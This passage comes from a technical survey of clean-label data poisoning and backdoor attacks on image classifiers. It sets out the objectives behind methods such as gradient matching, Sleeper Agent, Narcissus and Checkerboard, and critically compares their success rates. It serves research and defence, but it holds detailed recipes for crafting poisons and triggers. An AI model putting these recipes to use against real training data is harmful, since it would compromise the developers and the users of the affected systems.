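A poison that sits on top of the target in the attacker's surrogate model may land some distance away in the victim's network. In the example, the line could then pass between the two points. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, dealt with this by surrounding the target with several poisons. Their convex polytope attack looks for poisons x₁ to x_k, within a per-pixel limit, and weights c₁ to c_k that minimise

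$$\frac{\bigl\|f(t) - \sum_j c_j f(x_j)\bigr\|_2^2}{2\,\|f(t)\|_2^2} \qquad \text{with } c_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_j c_j = 1$$

When this reaches zero, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. A linear classifier scores each image by a weighted sum of its features plus a constant, so the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. If every poison scores as a frog, the target does too. For instance, if the poisons are at (8, 3) and (12, 2.6) and the target is at their average, (10, 2.8), no straight line can put both poisons among the frogs and leave the target out.

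The guarantee holds only in the feature space where the attacker did the calculation. If the target is near the edge of the region between the poisons, a slightly different network could easily place it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) therefore puts the target near the middle of the region, and reports success rates about 50% higher than the convex polytope attack on some victim models. It is also much faster than that attack. In timings from *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, one attack took 100 seconds with the bullseye method, 40 seconds with feature collision and over an hour with the convex polytope, all on the same graphics card.

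All of these methods rely on a feature space that exists before the victim trains and doesn't change much during training. If the victim starts from random parameters, the attacker has no such space to target.

### Training from scratch as a two-level problem

What the attacker wants in that case is easy to write down. If X_p is the set of poisons, x_t the target and y_adv the attacker's class, the problem is

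$$\min_{X_p}\ L\bigl(x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}},\, \theta^*(X_p)\bigr) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

The N examples in the inner sum include the poisons with their correct labels, and each poison must stay within the perturbation budget. The attacker chooses poisons at the outer level, and the victim trains at the inner level. Changing a pixel therefore affects the target only through the victim's training run. Biggio and colleagues solved a problem of this form for support vector machines by retraining after every small change to the poison. Doing the same for a deep network would mean tracing the effect of each pixel through roughly 100,000 training steps.

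Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, traced only two. Starting from some parameters θ₀, they computed two ordinary training steps on data that included the poisons, and then asked how the pixels should change to lower the attacker's loss after the second step:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0), \quad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1), \quad X_p \leftarrow X_p - \eta\, \nabla_{X_p} L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}, \theta_2)$$

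Here α is the victim's step size and η the attacker's. Poisons that they tuned on a single surrogate worked only on that surrogate at that point in its training. So they used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training, and averaged the results. After each update of the poisons, they trained every surrogate for one more epoch and restarted any that had finished training. Over 60 updates, this favoured poisons that pushed the victim in the right direction whatever stage it had reached. Making 500 poisons took about six hours on one GPU.

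The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 and slightly recolour the whole image. With 500 poisons in the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network design and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded against victims trained from scratch, at any number of poisons that Huang and colleagues tried. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on uploaded data without revealing how, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time with 250 poisons.

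Huang and colleagues found that the poisons were far from the target in feature space. The attack therefore avoids the usual requirement that all the poisons belong to the class the attacker wants the target assigned to. In one experiment, they spread poisons over all ten classes, 10% of the pool in total, and made the model assign a target bird to a wrong class of their choice in 40–50% of cases. In another, they altered only other pictures of birds and made the model classify a target bird as something else. Someone might evade a face-recognition system this way by uploading altered photographs of themselves under their true name. But both experiments needed 5,000 poisons.

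### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper route to the same goal. They began with the attack that a labelling check rules out, which is to add the target itself with the wrong label. That example would work because its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the parameters during training, lowers the attacker's loss directly. An attacker who can't add it can still try to make correctly labelled images push the parameters in the same direction. If g_t is the gradient of the mislabelled target and g_p the summed gradient of the poisons, the attacker minimises

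$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}, \theta), \quad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \delta_i, y_i, \theta)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_t = (3, 4) and g_p = (4, 3). The cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If the victim takes a training step of size 0.01 on the poisons, the attacker's loss falls by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24, although the victim is only training the model to classify the frogs correctly. Geiping and colleagues match the gradients' directions rather than their sizes because the sizes vary enormously during training.

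Geiping and colleagues also proved that if the victim's full training gradient keeps a positive cosine with g_t from some point on, and the steps are small enough, the attacker's loss falls at every step and the parameters approach a point where the loss can't easily fall further. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the target is misclassified at that point. It also assumes alignment throughout training, but the attacker computes it only at the final parameters of one surrogate. When they measured the cosine in a clean network, it was negative for most of training, so ordinary training pushes the target away from the wrong class. With the poisons in the pool, it stayed positive throughout.

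Developers usually crop, shift and mirror images at random during training, a practice called data augmentation, which makes the attack less effective unless the attacker accounts for it. With 500 poisons and a budget of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded every time against a victim who used no augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time against one who did. The success rate rose to 91% when the attacker simulated the same random crops while making the poisons.

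Geiping and colleagues ran their own comparison of four attacks on networks trained from scratch with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts, MetaPoison in 42.5%, the bullseye objective in about 4% and feature collision in about 1%. Each figure covers ten target images, with eight newly trained networks per image.

The saving in computation made it practical to attack ImageNet. Gradient matching took under four hours, whereas MetaPoison would have taken an estimated 500 days or more on one graphics processor. With 0.05% of the images poisoned within a budget of 8/255, a network trained from scratch misclassified the target 80% of the time. The attack was less effective against Cloud AutoML. With a budget of 32/255, the attacker's class was among the service's top five predictions in all five runs but came first in only one.

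A poisoning rate of 0.05% is large for an outside attacker. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so 0.05% of the dataset is about half of one class, and the 0.1% that Geiping and colleagues used in other experiments is nearly a whole class. To make a model classify an otter as a Labrador retriever, the attacker had to alter practically every Labrador image in the dataset. To estimate how much of a class one source might supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted where the first 100 results came from. The largest single source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 of them. An attacker who supplied 10% of one ImageNet class would control 0.01% of the dataset.

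The experiments also favour the attacker in how they add poisons. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* points out that these attacks normally replace clean images with altered copies instead of adding new ones, which leaves fewer clean images to counteract the poisons. The owner of a web page can replace their own photographs but not anybody else's.

### Starting from generated images

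Attackers who can place only a few dozen poisons need each one to have a larger effect. The methods above slightly alter randomly chosen photographs, but some photographs make much better starting points than others. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) generated the starting images instead.

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Souri and colleagues guided every step in two ways. An ordinary classifier steers the picture towards the attacker's class, so that it becomes a recognisable dog. A much weaker influence steers it towards a low gradient-matching loss for the chosen target. This second influence has to be weak, or the picture would start to turn into the target. The results look like normal dogs but tend to have the target's colours. The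 attacker then applies the usual gradient-matching changes, within the usual budget, and keeps only the poisons with the lowest loss.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, this method succeeded 30% of the time with 25 poisons and 70% of the time with 50, compared with 0% and 20% for ordinary gradient matching. On ImageNet, with 50 poisons and a budget of 8/255, it succeeded 40% of the time, while ordinary gradient matching always failed. Fifty images are about 4% of one ImageNet class, which is much closer to what one contributor could plausibly supply.

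The perturbation budget is less informative here because it limits the distance from a generated picture, not from a real photograph. The label is therefore correct only if people see a dog in the picture, and annotators labelled the generated starting images about as accurately as real ones. The attack still needs a larger budget than its ImageNet results suggest. On CIFAR-10, 50 poisons at 8/255 succeeded only 10% of the time, and 100 poisons at 16/255 succeeded 14% of the time against MobileNet-V2, a network of a different design.

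Souri and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model has to be trained on all or much of the dataset that the victim will use, and that the method generates many more images than it keeps. An attacker with that much access knows more than the web-page owner in the earlier examples, though access to a public dataset is free.

### The attacks under equal conditions

Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-wrote five of the attack papers discussed so far, and also the most cited attempt to deflate them, the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Starting from their re-creations of feature collision and the convex polytope attack, they changed one thing at a time:

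| Change to the original setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Limit of 8/255 per pixel | 7% | 80% |
| Augmentation and the most common training algorithm | 51% | under 20% |
| Victim's network differs from the surrogate | 4% | 16% |
| Frozen layers trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Target image mirrored left to right | 7% | 40% |

The original CIFAR-10 experiments for both attacks were described as transfer learning, but the victim's network had already trained on clean versions of the same images. When the network learned its features from a separate dataset, feature collision's success rate dropped to 16% while the polytope attack did better than before, so no single correction applies to every published figure.

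The mirrored-target result matters most outside the laboratory, where an attacker seldom knows the exact pixels that the system will receive. Geiping and colleagues motivate their attack with the example of a smuggler who wants to get one piece of luggage past a scanner, but a suitcase lies at a slightly different angle on every pass. Mirroring the target image cut the success rate from 92% to 7%, so an attack on physical objects looks doubtful, at least with feature collision. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test gradient matching this way, and it may hold up better, since the attacker could include several views of the suitcase as targets.

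They then gave every attack the same limit of 8/255 and the same randomly chosen targets. When the victim froze a network and trained only the last layer on 2,500 images, the attacker got 25 poisons. When the victim trained from scratch on all of CIFAR-10, the attacker got 500. They also ran a from-scratch test on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, where the attacker got 250 poisons, half the images in one class.

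| Attack | Frozen network, known to attacker | Frozen network, unknown to attacker | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

With frozen layers, an attack's success depends most on whether the attacker knows the victim's network. The bullseye attack's success rate falls from 85% to 8.5% without that knowledge. Adding more poisons can make up for some of this loss, but the number quickly becomes unrealistic. When Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 250 poisons, which was every image in the class, feature collision's success rate against a known network rose from 22% to 93%.

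For victims trained from scratch, the 26% for gradient matching is an average over three network designs, including 45% on the design that the attacker used as a surrogate and 8% on the least similar one, VGG11. Geiping and colleagues raised the figure for VGG11 to 35% and the average to 41% by making the poisons on six surrogates, two of each design. This works only if the victim's design is among the attacker's guesses, which is likely when most developers choose from a short list of standard networks. Bullseye's 44% on TinyImageNet is harder to explain, since feature-based attacks should fail there. It comes from 25 trials, so its standard error is about 10 points, which is too small for chance to explain the result.

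### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can hide that the typical targeted attack is either nearly certain to work or quite unreliable. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tested gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes. For each airplane and each of the nine wrong classes, it made 500 poisons and tested them on eight newly trained networks. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 attacks succeeded on all eight networks, and 17% succeeded on fewer than 40% of attempts.

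What separates the groups is how consistently clean networks get the image right while they train. The paper measures this by training 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and counting the share of the 4,000 resulting predictions that are correct. Among airplanes, the 50 that networks got right most consistently fell to 47% of attacks, and the 50 least consistent fell to 94%. Three pictures of cars show the range:

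| Share of correct predictions during clean training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 22% |
| 68% | 90% |
| 3% | 99% |

The last car hardly needs an attack, because clean networks almost never classify it as a car. Easy targets like this inflate the averages. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and wrong class, the clean network already predicted the class the attacker wanted, and the paper excluded these from its comparison of classes. The middle row is more worrying, because clean networks usually classify that image correctly and the attack still works nine times out of ten.

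A finished network's confidence in an image doesn't reveal whether the image was misclassified during training. Some airplanes that the final network classified with near-total confidence had been misclassified occasionally during training, and attacks on them succeeded 90% of the time, against 47% for airplanes that networks had classified correctly throughout. Shafahi and colleagues found a simpler version of this pattern in 2018. Their attacks succeeded on 70% of the 50 correctly classified airplanes with the lowest confidence, compared with 53% of random ones. Both findings fit the p-tampering result, though gradient matching, which isn't bound by that model's limits on the attacker, still succeeds on some of the most consistently classified images.

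The attacker's class matters too. Airplanes went over to the hardest wrong class in 57% of attempts and to the easiest in 74%, and for ships the figures were 67% and 93%. Cats and dogs, which clean networks confuse most often, were easy to push almost anywhere. To predict the class without running an attack, the paper computes how large a single gradient step on a clean network must be before it gives the attacker's answer:

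$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\ w_c - \eta\, g) = y_p\}$$

Here w_c are the clean parameters, g is the gradient of the loss for classifying the target x_t as the wrong class y_p, and f gives the network's output. Attacks are usually easier when δ is small, but the order was reversed for horses and, by a small margin, for cats.

Adding poisons helps only a little against hard targets. Going from 500 to 2,500 poisons raised success on the hardest CIFAR-10 images from 64% to 73%, while 50 poisons were enough for 70% success on the easiest. With frozen layers and feature collision, the attack succeeded on 1% of hard targets and 28% of easy ones. On TinyImageNet, though, the measure of difficulty failed. For one pair of classes, the images with the steadiest predictions during training were easier to poison than those with the least steady. The paper's explanation is that 500 images per class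 are too few for networks to learn the classes well, which makes their predictions during training too noisy to rank the images.

An image that clean networks classify consistently is harder to attack, but this offers less protection when the attacker can choose the image. The smuggler has only one suitcase and must target its image, however hard that is to attack. An attacker who only needs some prohibited item to get through can first train a few clean networks and choose the item those networks classify least reliably.

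## Backdoor attacks that use correctly labelled examples

Unlike a targeted attack, a backdoor has to teach the model a general rule such as "this pattern means bird". The simplest way to do this with correct labels is to add the trigger to pictures of birds and leave the labels alone. Turner and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets-style trigger, a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner, and it mostly failed. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the training images in a class, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

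When an example is correctly labelled, the picture already predicts the label, so the model learns little from the trigger. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example pushes up the score of its own class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that class. A clear photograph of a bird with p = 0.99 gives a push of 0.01. If the model gave "bird" a probability of only 0.05, the push would be 0.95, 95 times as strong, and part of it would go to the weights that respond to the trigger. A dirty-label attack, such as a picture of a truck labelled "bird", gets a strong push because the model gives "bird" a low probability, and the trigger is the only thing in the image that predicts the label.

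Correctly labelled examples can still teach the network to link the trigger to the target class if there are enough of them. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that correctly labelled BadNets poisons passed 90% success once they made up about 70% of the class. By then, the network's accuracy on clean pictures of that class had dropped from 94% to about 85%, while its accuracy on every other class stayed above 89%. A developer who checked accuracy class by class would notice the drop. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole class with their stronger attacks, the network got every clean test image of that class wrong because it had learned to rely only on the trigger to recognise the class.

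### Making the picture harder to classify

To fix this, Turner and colleagues proposed making the picture harder for the network to learn from while keeping it recognisable to a person. They did this in two ways, in both cases adding the trigger last and keeping the true label.

One way uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn lists of numbers, called latent vectors, into realistic pictures. Similar vectors produce similar pictures. To make a poison out of a frog, the attacker searches for the vector z₁ from which the GAN's generator G reproduces the frog photograph as closely as possible, and for a vector z₂ that reproduces a horse. The poison comes from a point between them:

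$$x = G\bigl((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\,z_2\bigr)$$

At τ = 0 the generator produces the frog, and at τ = 1 it produces the horse. Values in between produce a single animal that gradually changes from one to the other, rather than two overlaid photographs. At τ = 0.2 a person still sees a frog, but the image gives the network less evidence that it is one.

The other way borrows the small calculated changes of evasion attacks, but the attacker applies them to a training image, using a surrogate with parameters θ:

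$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta)$$

The attacker looks for the image within a distance ε of the original on which that network has the highest loss for the true label y. Changes that fool one network often fool others too, so the victim's network should also do badly on this image.

Bigger changes made both methods more successful but the labels less believable, because a frog image that is changed too much stops looking like a frog. Turner and colleagues chose limits of τ = 0.2 and an L2 change of 300, at which they judged that every image they inspected still matched its label. Within those limits, 75 perturbed images were enough for a success rate above 50% on half of the classes. Without the perturbation, correctly labelled poisons were ineffective with fewer than 300 images.

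The training loss supports their account of why this works. They poisoned 300 automobile images and tracked the network's loss on them throughout training, with and without the trigger. With the trigger, the loss was similar to that on clean images and often lower. Without it, the loss stayed high to the end, although the network classified ordinary test images well. This shows that the network was relying heavily on the trigger when it classified the poisoned images.

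Perturbation worked better than interpolation, especially when large changes were allowed. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because interpolated images are blurry. If a training image has few other useful features, the model can fit it by learning only a weak link between the trigger and the class, and at test time the contents of a sharp photograph override that link. A perturbed image contains features of another class, so the model has to learn a link strong enough to override them. An experiment with random noise supports this explanation. Adding a little noise to pictures of dogs before adding the trigger generally raised the attack's success rate, while adding a lot lowered it.

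A black-and-white square in the corner looks suspicious even when the label is correct, so Turner and colleagues also tried a fainter trigger that raises or lowers the existing pixel values by as little as 16 levels. With the faint trigger, 75 poisoned examples were no longer enough, but 300 were. Random flips and crops during data augmentation can move the corner pattern or cut it off, so they put a copy in all four corners. Augmentation then helped the attack, perhaps because it makes the ordinary task harder. At test time the attacker can show the trigger at full strength, and this worked nearly always wherever the faint trigger had worked more than 20% of the time.

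*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack's patches remain clearly visible even when partly transparent, and that the attack fails once they are faint enough to escape notice. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the attack in its published setting with 500 poisons and measured a success rate of 23%. The principle of using hard-to-classify poisons has held up better than the attack's original results.

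### Poisons that do not contain the trigger

A reviewer could notice the same marks in the corners of three hundred bird images even if every label is right. The marks also reveal the trigger before the attacker has used it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training data.

In one of their class pairs, the attacker wants coffeepots that carry a small coloured patch to pass for Scottish deerhounds. The attacker pastes the patch onto a photograph of a coffeepot, which the victim never sees, and then alters a photograph b of a deerhound until its features match those of the patched coffeepot s̃:

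$$x_p = \arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \qquad \text{with } \|x-b\|_\infty \le 16/255$$

This is feature collision with a patched image in place of the single target. One pair would only teach the network about one coffeepot with the patch in one place, so at every step Saha and colleagues drew new coffeepots, pasted the patch at random positions, matched each patched image to the nearest poison in feature space and reduced the distance between the two. The finished poisons are images of deerhounds labelled "deerhound".

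They tested this on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, using the AlexNet network with all but its last layer frozen. They added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the attacker's class and trained a classifier to tell the two classes apart. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture. A clean classifier recognised 98.7% of the patched images correctly. The poisoned one recognised only 43.7% and assigned the other 56% to the attacker's class. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point.

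The same experiment includes BadNets poisons, which carry the patch openly and have the wrong label. Since there are only two classes, the success rate is the share of patched images that the classifier gets wrong:

| Poisons added to 800 clean images | Wrong label, visible patch | Correct label, hidden patch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

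The differences are small beside the variation between class pairs, which was about 15 percentage points. Using correct labels therefore barely lowers the success rate here, but the setting strongly favours the attacker, who has the exact network that the victim will build on and leave mostly unchanged. In a variant where the attacker worked from an earlier layer, success dropped from about 50% to 35% when the victim retrained three layers instead of one. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded 36% of the time with 400 poisons and 63% with 1,000, which is nearly as many images as the target class has to begin with. The attack also works better with a single source class, the class whose images will carry the trigger. When Saha and colleagues wanted the patch to work on any of 19 other classes, the success rate was 31%.

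*Sleeper Agent* removes the need for a frozen network. Souri and colleagues used gradient matching, as in the targeted attacks on networks trained from scratch, but averaged over many patched images of the source class instead of using a single mislabelled target. They also made two additions. They chose as poisons the images of the attacker's class with the largest gradients, because these move the parameters most. They also retrained the surrogate on the poisoned pool four times while adjusting the poisons, because a surrogate trained only on clean data responds differently from a victim trained on poisoned data. Together, these additions raised the success rate by more than 250%.

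On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255 and a victim of the same design as the surrogate, the success rate depended heavily on the number of poisons:

| Poisons | Share of the training pool | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72% |
| 500 | 1% | 85% |

These rates are again for only one source class. Overall accuracy fell from 92.3% to 92.2% with 500 poisons. The attacker does not have to know the victim's network, but does need data from every class to train a good surrogate. Someone who contributes a few photographs to a large shared collection may not have that data, or even know which classes the developer will use.

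### Fitting the trigger to the class

Zeng and colleagues wanted an attack that needs no data from the other classes. They argue that earlier attacks needed so many poisoned examples because the trigger was arbitrary. A network learns to associate a coloured square with birds only after seeing many birds with squares. An attacker who can choose the trigger can instead pick a pattern that already resembles what the network uses to recognise birds.

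The attacker first trains a surrogate on a public dataset of the same general kind, which need not contain the attacker's class. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used TinyImageNet and made sure that the classes did not overlap. The attacker then trains the surrogate for five more epochs on images of the attacker's class alone. Finally, they look for a single pattern δ that makes the surrogate more certain about all of those images at once:

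$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{x \in D_t} L\bigl(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t\bigr)$$

Here t is the attacker's class and D_t is the set of images of that class that the attacker has. The attacker adds the pattern to a few of these images, leaves their labels unchanged and contributes them to the pool. The Narcissus pattern pushes each image further into its class, and the victim's network learns the pattern as one more sign of a bird. This is nearly the reverse of the method of Turner and colleagues, which pushes each image away from its class.

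An attack that points towards the middle of a class transfers well between networks, because that direction depends mostly on the images in the class. An attack that works at the boundary between two classes depends on where a particular network puts that boundary. Zeng and colleagues tried all nine pairings of three network designs as surrogate and victim, and the attack succeeded at least 82% of the time in each. It worked best with the most accurate surrogate, rather than the one most like the victim.

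With 25 poisoned bird images among the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time on images from the other nine classes. On PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs, three altered pictures of Miley Cyrus gave a success rate of 99.9%. The attack worked this well partly because the attacker limited the trigger to 16/255 in the poisoned training images but made it three times stronger in the images to be misclassified. Zeng and colleagues justify this by arguing that test images get less scrutiny than training images, often because the system has to respond in real time. That seems right for an automated service but less so for the staffed security desk.

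The attack seems to need the poisons to succeed. A pattern that raises the score for "bird" might also work on a clean network, but Zeng and colleagues report a success rate of 0.44% on their unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network.

### A trigger that needs no training data

Narcissus still requires the attacker to train a network. Yang and colleagues derive a trigger on paper, from an assumption about what photographs look like. They reason that every poison shows a different bird but the same trigger, so the trigger should stand out as far as possible from the ways in which photographs differ from one another. If Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how much pixel values vary and how they vary together, the trigger to look for is

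$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 1}\ \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This score is high for patterns that vary little from one photograph to another. Brightening the whole picture would be a poor trigger, because photographs often differ in brightness.

Estimating Σ would take data. Yang and colleagues replace it with the general observation that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and they restrict the trigger to changes in brightness that are the same in all three colours. If g_i is the change at pixel i, the problem becomes

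$$\max_{g \in [-1,1]^n}\ \lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where λ and β are any positive constants. Take a row of four pixels and set λ = 1. Raising all four by 1 gives a first sum of 0. Raising two and lowering two, as in (1, 1, −1, −1), gives 4, because only one neighbouring pair differs. Alternating them, as in (1, −1, 1, −1), gives 12, the highest possible value. In two dimensions the best pattern is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, for any choice of λ and β.

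The attacker needs pictures of the attacker's class to put the pattern on, but needs nothing to design the pattern. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10/255, 20 poisons gave a success rate of 95.7% without strengthening the pattern at test time. A single poisoned image among 50,000 gave 74.4%. An unpoisoned network assigned only about 5% of images with the checkerboard to the attacker's class, so the network learns the response from the poisons.

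To find out whether the theory picks the right pattern, Yang and colleagues compared it with others under the same conditions:

| Pattern added to 20 images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random colour noise | 0.6% |
| Random black-and-white noise | 4% |
| Checkerboard with 2 × 2 squares | 34% |
| Horizontal one-pixel stripes | 58% |
| Vertical one-pixel stripes | 84% |
| Pattern computed from all 50,000 images | 93% |
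| One-pixel checkerboard | 96% |

The checkerboard had the highest success rate, as the formula predicts, but the formula predicts the other results poorly. It gives random black-and-white noise and one-pixel stripes about the same score, because both change sign across about half of all neighbouring pairs. The noise worked 4% of the time, while the two striped patterns worked 58% and 84% of the time. A likely reason is that a regular pattern still looks much the same after a random crop has shifted the image, whereas fixed noise no longer lines up with itself. Yang and colleagues treat which pattern stands out and whether a network will learn it as separate questions, and they answer the second only by experiment.

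The results also cast doubt on the claim of Turner and colleagues that poisons must be hard to classify without the trigger, because nobody deliberately made these pictures harder to classify. The attack may work because the alternating pixels make a network less sure that the picture shows a bird, or because a network learns a sufficiently distinctive pattern even when the rest of the picture is enough to predict the label.

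The attack worked less well on other data and other networks. In a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attacker had to poison 520 of the 1,300 images in the class to reach a success rate of 83.8%, and with 460 the rate fell to 59%. Transformers, a network design that usually needs more training data, learned the trigger less well. With 20 poisons, the attack worked 50% of the time on one transformer and 36% on another.

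A one-pixel pattern is also fragile. Strong blurring at test time reduced the success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues raised it back to between 51% and 71% by using the 2 × 2 checkerboard and increasing the number of poisons from 20 to 100. Ordinary data collection may do similar damage, because shrinking a web picture to CIFAR-10's size averages neighbouring pixels. The experiments add the checkerboard to images that are already that small. The owner of a web page would have to publish a larger pattern that survives the shrinking, and would need to guess well how the developer will resize the picture.

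### Physical objects as triggers

An attacker can change every pixel of an uploaded file by a calculated amount, but can't do that to a person walking past a camera. A physical trigger is instead an object in the scene. Zeng and colleagues adapted their method to a small square patch, optimised to keep working when rotated, moved or slightly recoloured, but the poisons then contain a conspicuous patch. Dao, Doan and Wong used everyday objects as triggers and kept them out of the poisons (*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, AAAI 2026).

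The researchers photographed ten volunteers with seven accessories, including sunglasses and a fake beard, which gave 9,790 pictures with a trigger and 3,344 without. They combined these with pictures of 90 public figures to make a face-recognition task. For a second task, they photographed cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book and added the pictures to a public set of 45 other mammals. The attacker alters 10% of the images in the class they want the model to predict, about 30 pictures, by at most 16/255 per pixel. For example, to make the model classify a cat with a tennis ball as a koala, the attacker alters pictures of koalas. The version that worked best overall uses gradient matching, with mislabelled photographs of the real object in place of the single mislabelled target.

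The victim uses transfer learning and retrains either the last layer or all layers. Dao and colleagues compared their attack with two that use wrong labels. The first adds photographs of the source class with the real object and labels them as the attacker's class. The second pastes a digital picture of the object onto ordinary photographs.

| Trigger and layers retrained | Wrong label, real object | Wrong label, pasted object | Correct label, no object |
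|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, last layer | 99% | 73% | 95% |
| Sunglasses, all layers | 100% | 17% | 99% |
| Tennis ball, last layer | 90% | 73% | 95% |
| Tennis ball, all layers | 73% | 27% | 75% |
| Phone, last layer | 78% | 35% | 87% |
| Phone, all layers | 56% | 1% | 62% |

The pasted object does badly because the network memorises one fixed picture, and a real tennis ball never looks exactly like it. Dao and colleagues argue that their own attack does well because its poisons carry more general information about the object than roughly 30 mislabelled photographs can. They may be right, but with all layers retrained the gains over real objects are 2 and 5 points from three runs each, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The success rates are also probably somewhat too high, because Dao and colleagues measured success on all the trigger photographs, including the half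 they had used to craft the poisons.

The attacker also needs to craft the poisons on the victim's network architecture. Poisons crafted on ResNet18 alone succeeded 82% of the time against ResNet18 victims and less than 1% of the time against three other architectures. Poisons crafted on all four architectures together succeeded 87% to 94% of the time against three of them and 37% of the time against the fourth, a transformer.

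### What the correct label costs

A fair estimate of the cost holds the dataset and the number of poisons fixed. Zeng and colleagues did this on three datasets. They ran BadNets, and an older attack that blends a faint pattern into the picture, once with wrong labels and once with correct ones:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | PubFig, 3 poisons | TinyImageNet, 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, wrong labels | 88.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
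| BadNets, correct labels | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Blended pattern, wrong labels | 78.0% | 30.2% | 0.5% |
| Blended pattern, correct labels | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Hard-to-classify poisons, correct labels | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Narcissus, correct labels | 97.4% | 99.9% | 85.8% |

For a given trigger, attacks still work much less often with correct labels than with wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, correct labels lower BadNets' success rate by 85 points. In another comparison, Zeng and colleagues put a smooth, low-frequency trigger on 400 images, and it worked 90% of the time with wrong labels and 13% with correct ones. Narcissus overcomes this by optimising the trigger. The last row compares an optimised trigger with arbitrary ones, so it doesn't show that correct labels are better for the attacker than wrong ones. An attacker who controls the labels could optimise the trigger too.

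The size of the gain also depends on who measures it. With 20 poisons, a budget of 10/255 and little or no strengthening of the trigger at test time, Yang and colleagues got less than 1% success from Narcissus on CIFAR-10. The weaker trigger could explain much of that. But when they ran each rival attack with its own published settings and 500 poisons, Narcissus still reached only 50%, compared with the 97% reported in the original paper with 25. *Sleeper Agent* reached 61%, compared with 85% in its original paper. Yang and colleagues' own attack, Checkerboard, reached 100%, but new attacks usually beat their rivals in the papers that introduce them. Developers should therefore treat the lowest published number of poisons as possibly enough for an attack, but not as typical.

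Even if a few dozen poisons suffice, the correct label limits the attacker in other ways, which differ from attack to attack:

| Attack | Data the attacker needs | Knowledge of the victim's network | Images the trigger works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-classify poisons | Data from all classes, or a similar dataset | Weaker if the design differs | Any class |
| Hidden trigger | Images of the source class and the attacker's class | The exact downloaded network | One source class |
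| *Sleeper Agent* | Data from all classes | Not required | One source class |
| Narcissus | Images of the attacker's class and a related public dataset | Not required | Any class |
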